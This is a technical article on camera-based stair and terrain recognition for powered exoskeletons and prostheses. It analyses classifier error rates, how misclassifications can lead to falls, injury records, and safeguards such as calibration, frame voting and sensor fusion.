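Older software had the same weakness. *Deep leaning-based ultra-fast stair detection*, a 2022 paper, reports that methods built on hand-chosen visual features often mistake objects with a stair-like texture for stairs, because they lack a person's higher-level understanding. It proposes instead a neural network that learns both the texture and the meaning of a scene. StairNet's errors on tiles show that a network does not necessarily learn the meaning. If parallel lines are enough to label most training pictures correctly, training does little to make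 the network learn anything else.

The classifier missed staircases less often than it falsely reported them. It missed them when the stairs looked unusual, such as a staircase under repair with a wooden plank over the original material, or when the wearer looked left or right while climbing. From that angle, the stair edges slope across the image or run out of it, and a wall may fill much of the view.

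More pictures of tiles and planks would help with those cases, but the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Although Kurbis and colleagues mention several users of varying heights, ExoNet's own description says the images came from one walker, who was 30 years old, 1.8 metres tall and not wearing an exoskeleton. A camera worn by someone leaning forward on crutches would have a different view of the same staircase.

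### Scenes outside the label set

StairNet has no class for descending stairs. It leaves out six ExoNet classes, which contain 379,922 pictures, or 41% of ExoNet. Of these pictures, 51,284 show downward stairs, and the rest show seats, people, vehicles and close-up walls and doors. Neither dataset has a class for ramps, kerbs or escalators.

Kurbis and colleagues argue that the omission loses nothing relevant, because StairNet is only for recognising upward stairs and other scenes would need additional models. That is reasonable for a single-purpose dataset, but someone wearing a device may walk towards any of those scenes, and the classifier will still give the image one of the four labels.

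The confidence score does not reliably show when an image fits none of the labels. It depends only on the differences between the network's raw numbers, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged. Suppose a clear picture of stairs produces raw numbers of 8, 5, 5 and 4 for the four labels. An escalator might match all of the labels poorly and produce 1, −2, −2 and −3. The top label gets a score of 0.89 in both cases, so the score does not show that the escalator was a poor match for every label.

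Descending stairs are particularly difficult for the classifier because the steps are hard to see from above. On a staircase with steps 17 centimetres high and 28 centimetres deep, the step edges descend at a slope of 0.17 / 0.28, or about 0.61. A camera 1.3 metres high can see them only within 1.3 / 0.61, or about 2.1 metres, of the top edge. From further back, the image shows the floor ending but none of the steps below. StairNet's closest label for that scene is probably level ground, which would keep the exoskeleton walking.

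The networks were least accurate on ExoNet's two "other" classes. A bicycle, a pedestrian and a rubbish bin have no common appearance for a network to learn. Of the pictures that showed both level ground and such objects, the best network labelled 13.7% as level ground only, so an exoskeleton relying on that network would have no warning of the objects.

Rejecting low-scoring frames catches some unfamiliar scenes but also rejects many others. When Kurbis and colleagues ran their first network over 4.5 million unlabelled ExoNet frames, only 1.2 million scored above 0.9. The unlabelled frames included obstructed views and irrelevant scenes, which may account for some of the low scores. The team does not report how many high-scoring frames were also outside the four classes and would therefore pass a threshold.

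### What the percentages mean during a walk

An accuracy of 97.2% means that 2.8% of frames get the wrong label. At five frames a second, a minute contains 300 frames, so about 8 of them are wrong:

300 × 0.028 = 8.4

The errors probably come in clusters, because neighbouring frames look alike. A tiled floor that produces one false report may produce many in a row, while a plain corridor may produce none. Using several frames at once helps somewhat. A StairNet model that classified sequences of five frames reached 98.3% accuracy, which would leave about 5 errors a minute.

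The rarity of stairs has a larger effect on how reliable a stair report is. Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 shows an approach to stairs, and that the classifier recognises 91.7% of those frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Over 100,000 frames, or about five and a half hours of walking, this gives the following results:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to stairs | 100 | 92 |
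| Everything else | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,091 |

Only 92 of the 1,091 alarms are true, or about 8%. In general, for a share *p* of approach frames, a recall *r* and a false alarm rate *f*,

share of alarms that are true = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The 1% false alarm rate in the example matches StairNet's error rate on level ground, where every wrong label is some kind of stairs. Approaches make up 3.1% of the pictures in StairNet's dataset, and at that rate the same formula gives about 75% true alarms. With the same classifier, a smaller share of alarms is true in the example because a person who spends the day on one floor meets far fewer stairs than the dataset contains. To make even half of the alarms true when 1 frame in 1,000 shows an approach, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

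These figures are per frame, so a recall of 91.7% doesn't show how many staircases the classifier misses. At a walking speed of 0.4 metres per second and a rate of five frames per second, the last two metres before a staircase produce 25 frames. The classifier might miss about two of them at every staircase, which would do little harm if it recognised the rest. Or it might miss one staircase in twelve completely, perhaps because those staircases are made of an unusual material.

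### Extra training on rare scenes

To reduce the number of missed stairs, Kurbis and colleagues oversampled the rare classes by training the network repeatedly on the same pictures, with small random changes. They set a minimum number of images per class and tried five values between 25,000 and 400,000. The dataset has roughly 400,000 training pictures of level ground, so the highest value makes the four classes about equal in size. At that value, each of the roughly 8,300 training pictures of the end of a staircase appears nearly 50 times.

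Higher minimums lowered the overall validation accuracy and raised the accuracy of the rare classes. The team chose a minimum of 400,000 because missing a staircase could have worse consequences than falsely reporting one. Accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points for the end of the stairs and 0.3 for stairs. The team doesn't report the gain for the approach or exactly how much overall accuracy fell.

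Overall accuracy falls because the network has learned from a world in which stairs are as common as level ground. When a picture is ambiguous, it now favours stairs more often, and most ambiguous pictures in real walking are level ground. The confidence scores shift for the same reason. Suppose the network gives an approach 0.8 and level ground 0.2 after training on equal classes. Weighting those scores by StairNet's actual shares gives

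0.8 × 3.1 / (0.8 × 3.1 + 0.2 × 86) ≈ 0.13

so the chance of an approach is about 13%, if the original scores were accurate for equal classes. Developers can make this correction after training, but it would undo much of the intended shift towards reporting stairs. Repeating the pictures also adds no new staircases, so a network may still fail on a kind of staircase that the original pictures do not include.

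### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems have classes for some of the missing terrain. The Tread system, which Sarkar and colleagues published in October 2026, has a class for descending stairs and recognises 96.6% of the pictures that show them. The team also uses a simpler labelling rule, naming each picture after the terrain that fills its upper 60%. This gives mixed scenes a definite label without a separate class for transitions.

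Transitions remain harder to classify than steady walking. Tread's accuracy is 96.3% overall but falls to between 92.1% and 93.6% within 200 milliseconds of a change of terrain, where its error rate is about twice the average.

Tread also still reports stairs where there are none. It rarely confuses upward with downward stairs, and most of its errors are between stairs and level ground. It labels 4.7% of level-ground pictures as stairs. If that rate held in ordinary walking, with 1 frame in 1,000 showing upward stairs, only about 2% of its stair reports would be correct. The real figure may be higher, because some errors probably come from mixed scenes near a staircase, where the correct label is debatable. Sarkar's team also acknowledges that the system covers only level ground and stairs, so it has no labels for ramps or kerbs.

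Another approach is to detect stairs by their geometry instead of learning their appearance from labelled pictures. Sarkar and colleagues cite a 2025 hip exosuit by Tricomi and colleagues that does this and was 93.0% accurate overall on level ground and stairs. A geometric method might be less likely to confuse flat tiles with steps, but an overall accuracy figure cannot confirm that, and the two systems were tested on different people under different conditions.

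Researchers have also begun to try general-purpose models that process both images and language. *Interpretable Locomotion Prediction in Construction Using a Memory-Driven LLM Agent* (2025) argues that earlier work largely overlooked combining vision with speech, although people naturally use both to understand their surroundings and express what they want. GPT-4o scored about 88% in the construction study by Ahmadi and colleagues, but that result gives little indication of how such a model would handle a tiled floor or a staircase under repair.

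Such a model could describe an escalator as an escalator, which a classifier with four fixed labels cannot do. But the exoskeleton still has a limited set of locomotion modes, so its developers would have to decide in advance what it should do when the description is correct but no mode fits.

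## How a wrong classification becomes a fall or an injury

A wrong classification can cause harm only once the controller acts on it. Whether the wearer then falls depends largely on when in the step the error takes effect and whether they can move their own legs.

The three errors below happen in a rigid exoskeleton that walks at 0.4 metres per second in 30-centimetre steps. Each stair is 17 centimetres high and 28 centimetres deep, as before. The arithmetic is simplified, so the results are approximate.

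### A missed stair going up

In level walking the hip and knee bend just enough to carry the foot a few centimetres above the floor. If the classifier has missed a staircase, the toe strikes the riser, the vertical face of the first step. The foot covers 60 centimetres in each swing, so if the swing lasts half a second, it moves at an average of 1.2 metres per second, three times as fast as the body.

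The foot stops against the riser while the body keeps moving. As the error in the joint angles grows, the low-level controller drives the motors harder. If the hip motor's torque reaches 90 newton-metres, a leg 0.9 metres long presses on the riser with a force of about 100 newtons. The riser pushes back with equal force almost a metre below the body's centre of mass, which tips the trunk forward.

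To stop the fall, a foot or a crutch has to take weight far enough in front of the body. If the body behaves like an upside-down pendulum, the minimum distance ahead of the centre of mass is

distance = *v* × √(*h* / *g*)

where *v* is the forward speed, *h* the height of the centre of mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a centre of mass one metre high, the distance is 13 centimetres at 0.4 metres per second and 38 centimetres at an ordinary walking pace of 1.2. Slow walking therefore helps, and a crutch already planted well ahead may be enough. The push from the riser makes the required distance longer.

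A healthy person who trips early in the swing usually lifts the foot over the obstacle. If the trip happens late in the swing, they usually put the foot down short of the obstacle and step with the other leg. Both reactions require feeling the toe strike and moving a leg within a fraction of a second. A wearer with a complete spinal cord injury can do neither, so they have to notice the jolt in the trunk and react with the arms.

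A correct label can also arrive too late. Once the foot has left the floor, it may reach the riser in 0.3 seconds, and the motors would have to raise it more than 17 centimetres in that time.

### A missed stair going down

If an exoskeleton at the top of a staircase misclassifies the stairs as level ground, it swings the leg forward and straightens the knee to land on a floor that is not there. A controller that waits for load on the foot will then hold the leg out in the air, while one that follows a timed path may begin the next step before the front foot has landed.

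When people walk downstairs, the knee of the standing leg bends under load and lowers the body gradually. In level-walking mode the exoskeleton makes things worse by keeping that knee nearly straight, so the body can only get lower by tipping forward over the ankle. A rigid leg 0.9 metres long has to lean about 36 degrees to lower the hip by 17 centimetres, which puts the hip half a metre ahead of the ankle and past the first step.

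The landing can injure the wearer even if they stay upright. In the worst case, where the body drops freely, the average force on landing is

force ÷ body weight = 1 + drop / stopping distance

A leg that bends and stops the body over 10 centimetres bears a force of 2.7 times the combined weight of wearer and device, compared with 9.5 times for a straight leg that stops it over 2 centimetres. Bones below a spinal cord injury often become thin, and some would break under forces that healthy bones withstand.

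While their weight is over the standing foot, the wearer can still correct this error by leaning back or pushing on the crutches. They may first notice it when a crutch tip doesn't touch the floor. Once their weight has moved past the front of that foot, only a handrail or another person is likely to help.

Researchers who work on powered legs regard the change from level walking to stair descent as especially dangerous. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, a 2015 review, uses it as an example of a transition where a recognition error may endanger the user. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* uses the top of a descending staircase to illustrate where errors are most likely to injure someone.

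### A false stair on flat ground

When the classifier labels a flat floor as stairs, the exoskeleton bends the hip and knee too far. The foot rises above the height of the imaginary step, and the controller plans to set it down on that step. The foot then either hovers or drops 17 centimetres with the knee still bent. If the controller goes on to the next stage of climbing, it straightens that knee to lift the body and pushes the wearer off balance. Medical Design Briefs' *Studying How Power Prosthetics Fail* describes the same error in a powered artificial leg, which steps up instead of forward and could cause a fall.

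The high lift also keeps the wearer on one leg for longer. If the body's weight is slightly to one side of the standing foot and nothing corrects it, the sideways distance grows as

distance after time *t* = starting distance × cosh(*t* × √(*g* / *h*))

where cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. A starting distance of 2 centimetres becomes 5 centimetres after half a second and 12 centimetres after 0.8 seconds. If the sole is 10 centimetres wide, the weight is over its edge in the first case and well outside it in the second.

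If the exoskeleton switches to climbing mode while the leg is carrying weight, the knee may bend too far and buckle.

A false stair is probably the least dangerous of the three errors, because there is solid floor under the foot and the wearer can brace with crutches while the leg is in the air. It may also be the most frequent, because most walking is away from stairs.

### Why working legs make the error milder

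An exosuit or light hip device adds only part of the force for each step. The π6, the consumer device with terrain cameras, produces 16 newton-metres of torque, enough to hold a relaxed, straight 12-kilogram leg about 21 degrees in front of vertical. That is too little to lift the foot onto a wrongly detected step against the wearer's will. If the device misses a real staircase, the wearer lifts the leg as usual but gets help of the wrong strength or at the wrong moment.

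*Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* describes a research device that assists the hip. Its developers consider a wrong mode less likely to cause a fall because the device moves freely from side to side. Their software recognised changes of terrain 300 to 1,000 milliseconds late on average, long enough for the wearer to receive a push meant for the previous terrain. They expect such mismatches to make the wearer use more energy and, over long use, to increase the risk of falling. That risk probably matters more for an older person with weak legs than for a hiker.

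In a rigid exoskeleton, a wearer with a complete spinal cord injury cannot push back against a wrong step. They learn to time their trunk and arm movements to the device's steps, which takes 12 to 24 training sessions on average, according to MSKTC's patient guide *Exoskeleton and Spinal Cord Injury*. If the device unexpectedly takes a climbing step, they will be leaning for a level one.

The weight of the machine makes a fall harder to stop. The Atalante exoskeleton weighs 80 kilograms, so a companion who tries to catch it with a 75-kilogram wearer inside has to hold up to 155 kilograms. A trial of Eve, Wandercraft's home exoskeleton, excluded companions who were not strong enough to hold the device if it lost its balance, according to the criteria listed by TrialX, a directory of clinical studies.

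### Experiments that imposed errors on purpose

Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015), in *Effects of Locomotion Mode Recognition Errors on Volitional Control*, tested how wrong modes affect people wearing a powered above-knee prosthesis, an artificial leg with a motorised knee, in five able-bodied people and two amputees. The researchers deliberately applied four types of recognition error, varying how long each lasted and when in the step it began. They assessed stability through measurements and the participants' own reports.

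Some of the errors did not disturb balance at all. The effect depended on the stage of the step and on how much the error changed the mechanical work at the knee, which is

work = ∫ *τ* × *ω* d*t*

where *τ* is the torque at the knee and *ω* the speed at which it turns. Zhang and colleagues called the errors that threatened balance "critical errors" and proposed judging recognition software by these as well as by its accuracy.

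In a 2012 pilot by the same researchers, one able-bodied man walked on a treadmill in the prosthesis, with a harness and parallel bars to protect him. Every few strides, the software replaced the settings for level walking with those for standing, climbing a ramp or descending one. The table shows which of these errors felt unstable to him when they lasted 300 milliseconds.

| Stage of the step | Wrong modes that felt unstable |
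|---|---|
| Foot on the ground, knee bending under load | Standing, ramp up, ramp down |
| Foot on the ground, knee straightening | Ramp up |
| Push-off | Standing |
| Foot in the air, knee bending | Standing |
| Foot in the air, knee straightening | None |

Six of the 15 combinations felt unstable at 300 milliseconds, five at 200 and none at 100. The knee was most sensitive just after the foot landed. At that stage, the ramp-climbing settings made it bend too far, and a change of only 0.3 joules made him feel unstable. He tolerated some changes of about 2 joules at push-off. The standing settings kept the knee too straight during the swing.

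A camera classifier that labels five frames a second holds each label for 200 milliseconds. If the controller acted on every label immediately, a single wrong label could last long enough to disturb balance. But the evidence that errors this brief disturb balance is one man's impressions, and none of the wrong modes was for stairs.

The group later studied delay as well as error. According to *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, a 2021 review, the researchers proposed a range of times within which the prosthesis can safely change modes when the terrain changes. This range sets the vision software a deadline in each step, after which acting on even a correct label may be unsafe.

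### What carries over to exoskeletons

The importance of timing should carry over, since any walking machine is most sensitive to a wrong setting when the affected leg is taking weight. The finding that similar modes are less dangerous to confuse should also carry over. The 2015 control review notes that mistaking a ramp for level ground is often harmless because the movements are so similar.

Amputees' tolerance for classification errors probably does not carry over to paralysed exoskeleton wearers. An amputee has one healthy leg to recover with, and feels the hip and the rest of the thigh move. A rigid exoskeleton drives both legs, and the wearer may feel neither. The prosthetic knee in the pilot also gave way somewhat under load, because each mode set its stiffness, damping and resting angle. An exoskeleton that plays back a fixed path applies more force when something blocks it. Errors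 that amputees hardly notice might therefore be critical in an exoskeleton, and a classifier with a good record on a prosthesis would need new tests.

Errors too small to cause a fall can still damage trust. *Intuitive and versatile bionic legs*, a 2024 article, says prosthesis users find classification errors hard to understand and compensate for, because they cannot see how their muscle signals lead to the leg's behaviour. Wearers can be alert for errors when they approach a transition such as a staircase. Errors during steady walking are harder to anticipate and more frustrating than those at transitions, according to the study that warned about the top of the stairs.

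If an exoskeleton wrongly detects stairs several times in an empty corridor, its wearer may well slow down or go back to choosing modes by hand. After weeks without an error, a wearer may instead stop watching for edges that the camera could miss, which could be more dangerous.

### Fractures and falls on record

The exoskeletons in the injury records did not use cameras to choose their movements. Wearers or operators selected the mode by hand, and on many devices a shift of the wearer's weight triggered each step (Paralyzed Veterans of America, 2024). The figures therefore describe the hazards of powered walking in general, not the additional risk of vision errors.

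Fractures are the best documented serious injury. Lifeward (2026) reported leg fractures with 3% of all ReWalk devices prescribed since 2013, and 0.3% for the years 2020 to 2025. It found none among 97 German users followed since 2018. The company credits better devices and training. However, the German result is weaker evidence than it looks, because when none of *n* people has had an event, the true share could still be as high as about 3 / *n* (with 95% confidence). For 97 people that is about 3%, the same as the worldwide figure since 2013.

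*Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* (Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues, 2026) reports that other studies of people with high spinal cord injuries found a similar fracture rate of 3.4%. It also cites research in which mechanical problems contributed to 73.8% of observed injuries. For example, an exoskeleton joint that is out of line with the wearer's knee can load the bone on every step, even if the wearer never falls.

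A study sponsored by Wandercraft covers 33 patients in three French rehabilitation centres and 546 sessions between 2019 and 2024. One patient had to stop because of low blood pressure, dizziness and fatigue, and nobody broke a bone. The exoskeleton is designed for use with a safety rail. The study sorted harmful events into injuries, skin damage, pain and circulation problems, so a stumble that the rail or a therapist stopped without injury would not fit any category.

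Such stumbles are a known hazard of the same product line. In April 2025, Wandercraft warned American clinics that its Atalante X could lose its balance sideways and cause the patient to fall. Operators had to keep at least one hand on the handles throughout each session until the company could provide further instructions. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) lists three affected devices and gives the cause as use error.

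*FDA-cleared exoskeleton puts spinal-cord patients back on their feet* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports on a study of Eve with 16 pairs of patients and caregivers. They had 17 incidents, eight of them related to the device, mostly skin irritation and muscle spasms. There was one fall, without injury. Three American sites took part in the trial supporting Eve's clearance, according to *FDA Clears First Self-Balancing Personal Exoskeleton* (2026) by the Kessler Foundation, one of the research sites.

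With one fall among 16 users, the true share of users who fall could be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. A 2026 study of seven long-term ReWalk home users reported no falls, but with so few people the true share could still be as high as 35%. People who keep using an exoskeleton for years may also be those who had few problems with it.

Reports to regulators cover more devices but contain less detail about each event. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for powered exoskeletons lists 17 adverse-event reports from 2021 to 2025, 12 of them from the last two years. The injury codes include six for bone fractures, two for limb fractures and one for a hip fracture, but one report can have several codes. One report describes an unstable device, and one describes a device that tipped over. The most common device code, used in seven reports, means that nobody identified a problem with the device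 or its use.

The page does not give the number of users or steps, so a rate cannot be calculated from these counts. Clinical trials have a related problem. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, an August 2026 review of 38 studies, found that most reported no serious device-related events, but the studies monitored and recorded such events in very different ways.

Low use also keeps the number of falls down. In an American trial, paralysed veterans who had a ReWalk at home took about 3% as many steps in it as a sedentary person without a walking impairment takes, according to Exoskeleton Report's *Personal Use Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis 2016-2021* (2024). If a wearer who fell once a year began to walk as much as that sedentary person, they would fall about 33 times a year at the same risk per step. Automatic mode selection is supposed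 to make exoskeletons easier to use. If people walked more as a result, falls could increase even if each step were slightly safer.

In these records, the error most like a misclassification is a wearer selecting the wrong mode by hand. The FDA's page has one report coded as incorrect control or treatment settings, and ReWalk's maker listed wrong mode selection among the causes of the device's three stair-related events in Europe. In those cases, though, the wearer had stopped and pressed a button, so they at least knew the exoskeleton was about to change its movement.

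## Checks between the classification and the motors

Developers can put checks between the classifier and the high-level controller so that fewer wrong labels cause a wrong step. The checks test how likely the label is to be right, whether successive images get the same label, whether data from other sensors are consistent with it, and whether the leg can safely change mode at that point in the step. Each check also delays or discards some correct labels.

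### Turning a score into a probability

A controller can treat a confidence score as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated. To test this, developers run the classifier on labelled pictures, group the results by score, and compare the average score in each group with the share of correct labels. The expected calibration error combines the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of pictures in group) × |accuracy of group − average score of group|

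Suppose half the pictures have an average score of 0.95 but only 85% of their labels are correct, and the other half average 0.70 with 65% correct. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.075.

Neural networks are often overconfident in this way. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw numbers by a constant that the developers fit using pictures left out of the network's training. With a constant of 2, the raw numbers 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the score for stairs falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The label stays the same, but a controller with a threshold of 0.8 would no longer act on it.

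Zhong and colleagues' 2020 work on prosthetic legs estimated the uncertainty more directly. It ran the terrain network 40 times on each input, randomly switching off about a tenth of the network's units each time. If the 40 predictions differ widely, the network has probably not learned enough about that kind of scene. The network also estimated how much image noise affected its prediction. A second, smaller network converted these measures into one probability that the label was correct.

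On the test videos, this probability matched the actual accuracy better than ordinary confidence scores, which tended to be too high. The labels were about as accurate as those of a standard network, so the benefit was in identifying which labels to doubt. The researchers suggest that a device could alert the user or switch to a default safe mode when the probability is low. They also tested the software on an amputee whose videos they had not used for training, and the probabilities were similarly reliable.

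About a tenth of the images showed stairs, a much larger share than a wearer is likely to see at home, so stair probabilities calibrated on those images would likely be too high there. Developers would need to recalibrate them with data from ordinary days of walking.

Another method, conformal prediction, gives a list of possible labels instead of one. The developers take, say, 1,000 labelled pictures that they did not use for training and find the score that the correct label reached in 95% of them. If that score is 0.15, the software lists every label that scores at least 0.15 on a new picture. The list will include the correct label about 95% of the time, provided the new pictures resemble the 1,000. If the labels score 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the list has only one label, and the controller can act on it. If stairs score 0.55 and level ground scores 0.40, the list has both, so the software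 should abstain.

The 95% is an average over all pictures. If 95% of them show level ground, the method could reach its target while missing every staircase. Setting a separate threshold for each label avoids this, but requires enough pictures of each kind of terrain.

Neither temperature scaling nor conformal prediction reliably detects a scene that fits none of the labels. In the earlier example, a staircase and an escalator both had a top score of 0.89, although the raw numbers for the escalator were much lower. Developers can therefore check the overall size of the raw numbers:

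total = log Σ exp(*z*i)

The total is 8.1 for the staircase and 1.1 for the escalator, so a threshold between the two would reject the escalator. The threshold works only if an unfamiliar scene produces low raw numbers, but a tiled floor whose joints resemble stair edges might produce high ones.

### When to switch and when to ask

Even a well-calibrated probability does not determine what the exoskeleton should do. That also depends on how harmful each error would be. Let *p* be the probability of stairs ahead, *M* the cost of missing them and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If the exoskeleton continues in level walking, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If it switches to stair climbing, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Switching is better when

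(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed staircase is four times as bad as a false alarm (*M* = 4, *F* = 1), the threshold is 0.2. The exoskeleton should then switch whenever the probability of a staircase is above 0.2, even if there is probably no staircase.

A device that can ask the wearer has a third choice. Let *A* be the penalty for interrupting the wearer. If the wearer always answers correctly and in time, asking is better than walking on when *p* > *A* / *M*, and better than switching when *p* < 1 − *A* / *F*. With *A* = 0.2, the device should ask whenever *p* is between 0.05 and 0.8.

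| Probability of stairs | Cost of walking on | Cost of switching | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.20 | Walk on |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Switch |

These values are only illustrative. The manufacturer would have to set the real ones, with clinicians who know how badly a fall could injure a particular wearer and with wearers who know how disruptive the questions are. Stairs leading down would need a higher *M* than stairs leading up. If *M* were 20, the device should start asking at a probability of 0.01.

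The consequences of a recognition error also depend on the device. *Personalized Control for Lower Limb Prosthesis Using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that a missed recognition may cause a fall in a powered leg. With the prosthetic ankle it describes, which only changes its stiffness, a miss would more likely reduce the benefit than injure the wearer. An exosuit may likewise need fewer questions than a rigid exoskeleton.

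Overconfidence is dangerous under this rule. If the score is 0.85 but the true probability is 0.6, the exoskeleton will switch without asking when it should have asked.

In the earlier example of a day with few stairs, only 8% of the alarms were true. A probability of 0.08 falls within the range where the device asks the wearer, but there were 1,091 alarms in about five and a half hours. If the device asked about each one, the wearer would face nearly 200 questions an hour and would soon stop paying attention. The software therefore has to remove most false alarms before it decides whether to ask.

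### Voting over several frames

One way to remove them is to take a majority vote over several frames. If each frame has a 3% chance of error and the errors are independent, three or more of five frames are wrong with a probability of

10 × 0.03³ × 0.97² + 5 × 0.03⁴ × 0.97 + 0.03⁵ ≈ 0.00026

That is 0.026%, more than 100 times lower than for a single frame.

In practice, neighbouring frames look alike and tend to share their errors. If half of the 3% error rate comes from scenes such as tiled floors, where all five frames are misclassified together, the vote will still be wrong about 1.5% of the time.

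*Sequential Decision Fusion for Environmental Classification in Assistive Walking* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much voting helps. Five able-bodied people and three above-knee amputees walked with a depth camera mounted above the knee, and the software classified the terrain as level ground, stairs up, stairs down, ramp up or ramp down. The table compares the results with a calculation of what a three-frame vote would achieve if the errors were independent.

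| Method | Accuracy indoors | Accuracy outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames | 94.83% | 90.74% |
| Vote over three frames | 96.33% | 93.71% |
| Vote over three frames, if errors were independent (calculated) | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Hidden Markov model | 97.42% | 96.33% |

Voting removed about 30% of the errors. With independent errors, it would have removed about 85% indoors and 74% outdoors.

Voting helps only if the individual frames are right more often than not, so it can make the result worse at transitions. In a comparison by Murray and colleagues, four earlier terrain classifiers were 73% to 95% accurate on pictures containing one kind of terrain, but 33% to 59% accurate on pictures resembling the change from level ground to upward stairs. If each frame has a 40% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a majority of five frames is right 32% of the time.

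The hidden Markov model in the table also takes into account that people usually stay on the same terrain from one frame to the next, and that stairs and ramps usually connect to level ground. The researchers used these assumptions to assign a probability to each change of terrain. After each new frame, the model combines those probabilities with its previous estimate and the classifier's scores.

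A simplified example has only level ground and stairs, with a 5% chance of changing between them at each frame. The person starts on level ground, and a frame then scores stairs at 0.9. The estimated probability of stairs is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

A second frame with the same score raises the estimate to 0.82. With the costs above, the exoskeleton would ask after the first frame and switch after the second. An uncertain frame has less influence than it would in a simple vote. If the classifier had scored stairs at only 0.6 in the first frame, the estimate after that frame would have been 0.07.

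The calculation still treats every frame as new evidence. If a tiled floor scores 0.9 for stairs in three frames in a row, the estimate reaches 0.97 even though all three frames contain the same misleading pattern. The researchers also applied the model only to recordings, not to a powered leg using its results.

Both methods use up some of the warning distance. At 15 frames a second, voting needed six frames to reach 96.5% outdoors, while the hidden Markov model needed two. A wearer moving at 0.4 metres per second walks 16 centimetres during the first delay and 5 during the second. A slower camera uses up more. At five frames a second, a five-frame vote changes when the third frame of the new terrain arrives, by which time the wearer may have walked up to 24 centimetres. That leaves enough distance if the staircase first appears two metres ahead, but not if it appears a step away.

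### Comparing the camera with other sensors

A second sensor can catch errors that persist from frame to frame if it does not fail for the same reasons as the camera. Zhong's team combined the cameras on the glasses and the shin by choosing the label with the higher calibrated probability. This method predicted terrain one second ahead with 93.8% accuracy. A network that processed both images together reached 95.2%, but training it required synchronised recordings from both cameras. Using both cameras instead of one improved stair recognition by up to 10%.

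Motion and muscle sensors are more independent of the image, since glare and darkness do not affect them. *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis Towards Unified, Tuning-Free Assistance* (2026) describes a controller that adapts a prosthesis to stairs and ramps using only the mechanical sensors on the device. The controller adjusted too little on shallow ramps, where the sensor readings resemble those of level walking.

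In *Gait environments recognition via synaptic convolutional neural network with memory autapses*, Feng, Hao and colleagues (2026) placed stretch sensors over the joints and wrapped the leg in air-filled bands that measure the pressure of swelling muscles. Unlike muscle electrodes, the bands do not need direct contact with the skin. The team recorded ten healthy adults on level ground, stairs and ramps.

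These signals can confirm or contradict a camera's label, but they usually arrive late. They are also less informative in a rigid exoskeleton, where the joint sensors mainly record the movement the controller commanded. Force sensors under the feet are more useful there because they can detect that a foot has landed too early or not at all, but only after the wrong step has begun.

Requiring two sensors to agree also has a cost. Suppose the camera classifier recognises 91.7% of approaches to stairs and raises a false alarm on 1% of other frames, as before. A second sensor recognises 95% and raises a false alarm on 5%. If their errors are independent and 1 frame in 1,000 shows an approach, the results are as follows:

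| Rule for reporting stairs | Approaches recognised | False alarm rate | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 91.7% | 1% | 8% |
| Both sensors agree | 87.1% | 0.05% | 64% |
| Either sensor reports stairs | 99.6% | 5.95% | 2% |

Agreement makes the reports far more reliable but raises the share of missed approach frames from 8.3% to 12.9%. The resulting probability of 64% is still below the 80% needed to switch without asking, so agreement should prompt the exoskeleton to ask the wearer.

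### Checking the shape of the ground

A depth camera can test a stairs label by checking for a step. Tiles can have parallel lines like stairs, but they are flat, while an ordinary stair rises about 17 centimetres. In the earlier stereo camera example, the distance error was about 2 centimetres at two metres and 8 centimetres at four, so a staircase should be much easier to confirm at two metres than at four.

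Exosense, the camera system that Wang and colleagues attached to a Wandercraft exoskeleton, uses such measurements to map where the device could walk. It divides the floor into 2-centimetre squares. For each square, the software finds the largest height difference from any other square within one stride and calculates

score = 1 − min(largest height difference / maximum step height, 1)

The researchers set both the stride and the maximum step height to 20 centimetres. Their method gives a flat area a score of 1 and a wall a score of 0. When they compared the results with areas they had marked by hand as walkable or not, the best threshold was 0.5, which gave an F-score of 0.93. A method that used the slope of each surface stayed below 0.87, partly because it tended to treat the vertical faces of steps as obstacles.

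At that threshold, terrain counts as passable only if its largest height difference is below 10 centimetres. An ordinary 17-centimetre step scores 0.15 and would count as impassable, so a machine that climbs full-sized stairs would need different settings.

On the staircase, 90% of the mapped points were within 1.85 centimetres of a laser scan. The largest error was 6.6 centimetres, though most of the biggest errors were on the vertical faces, which this kind of map represents poorly.

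Exosense can also recognise a place it has mapped before. On an 80-metre walk, it matched its position to an earlier map about 60 times. A map of the wearer's home could show that a doorway leads to a staircase before the camera can see the stairs clearly. But the exoskeleton was remotely controlled and not guided by the maps, so the test measured the maps' quality, not whether they prevent falls.

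In 2022, Ramanathan, Luo and colleagues connected a depth camera to an exoskeleton (*Visual Environment perception for obstacle detection and crossing of lower-limb exoskeletons*). Poor lighting and shiny surfaces can create false obstacles in a depth image, so their software compares each possible obstacle with the surrounding floor. It discards the object as noise only if both its colour and its shape resemble the floor, which favours false alarms over missed obstacles.

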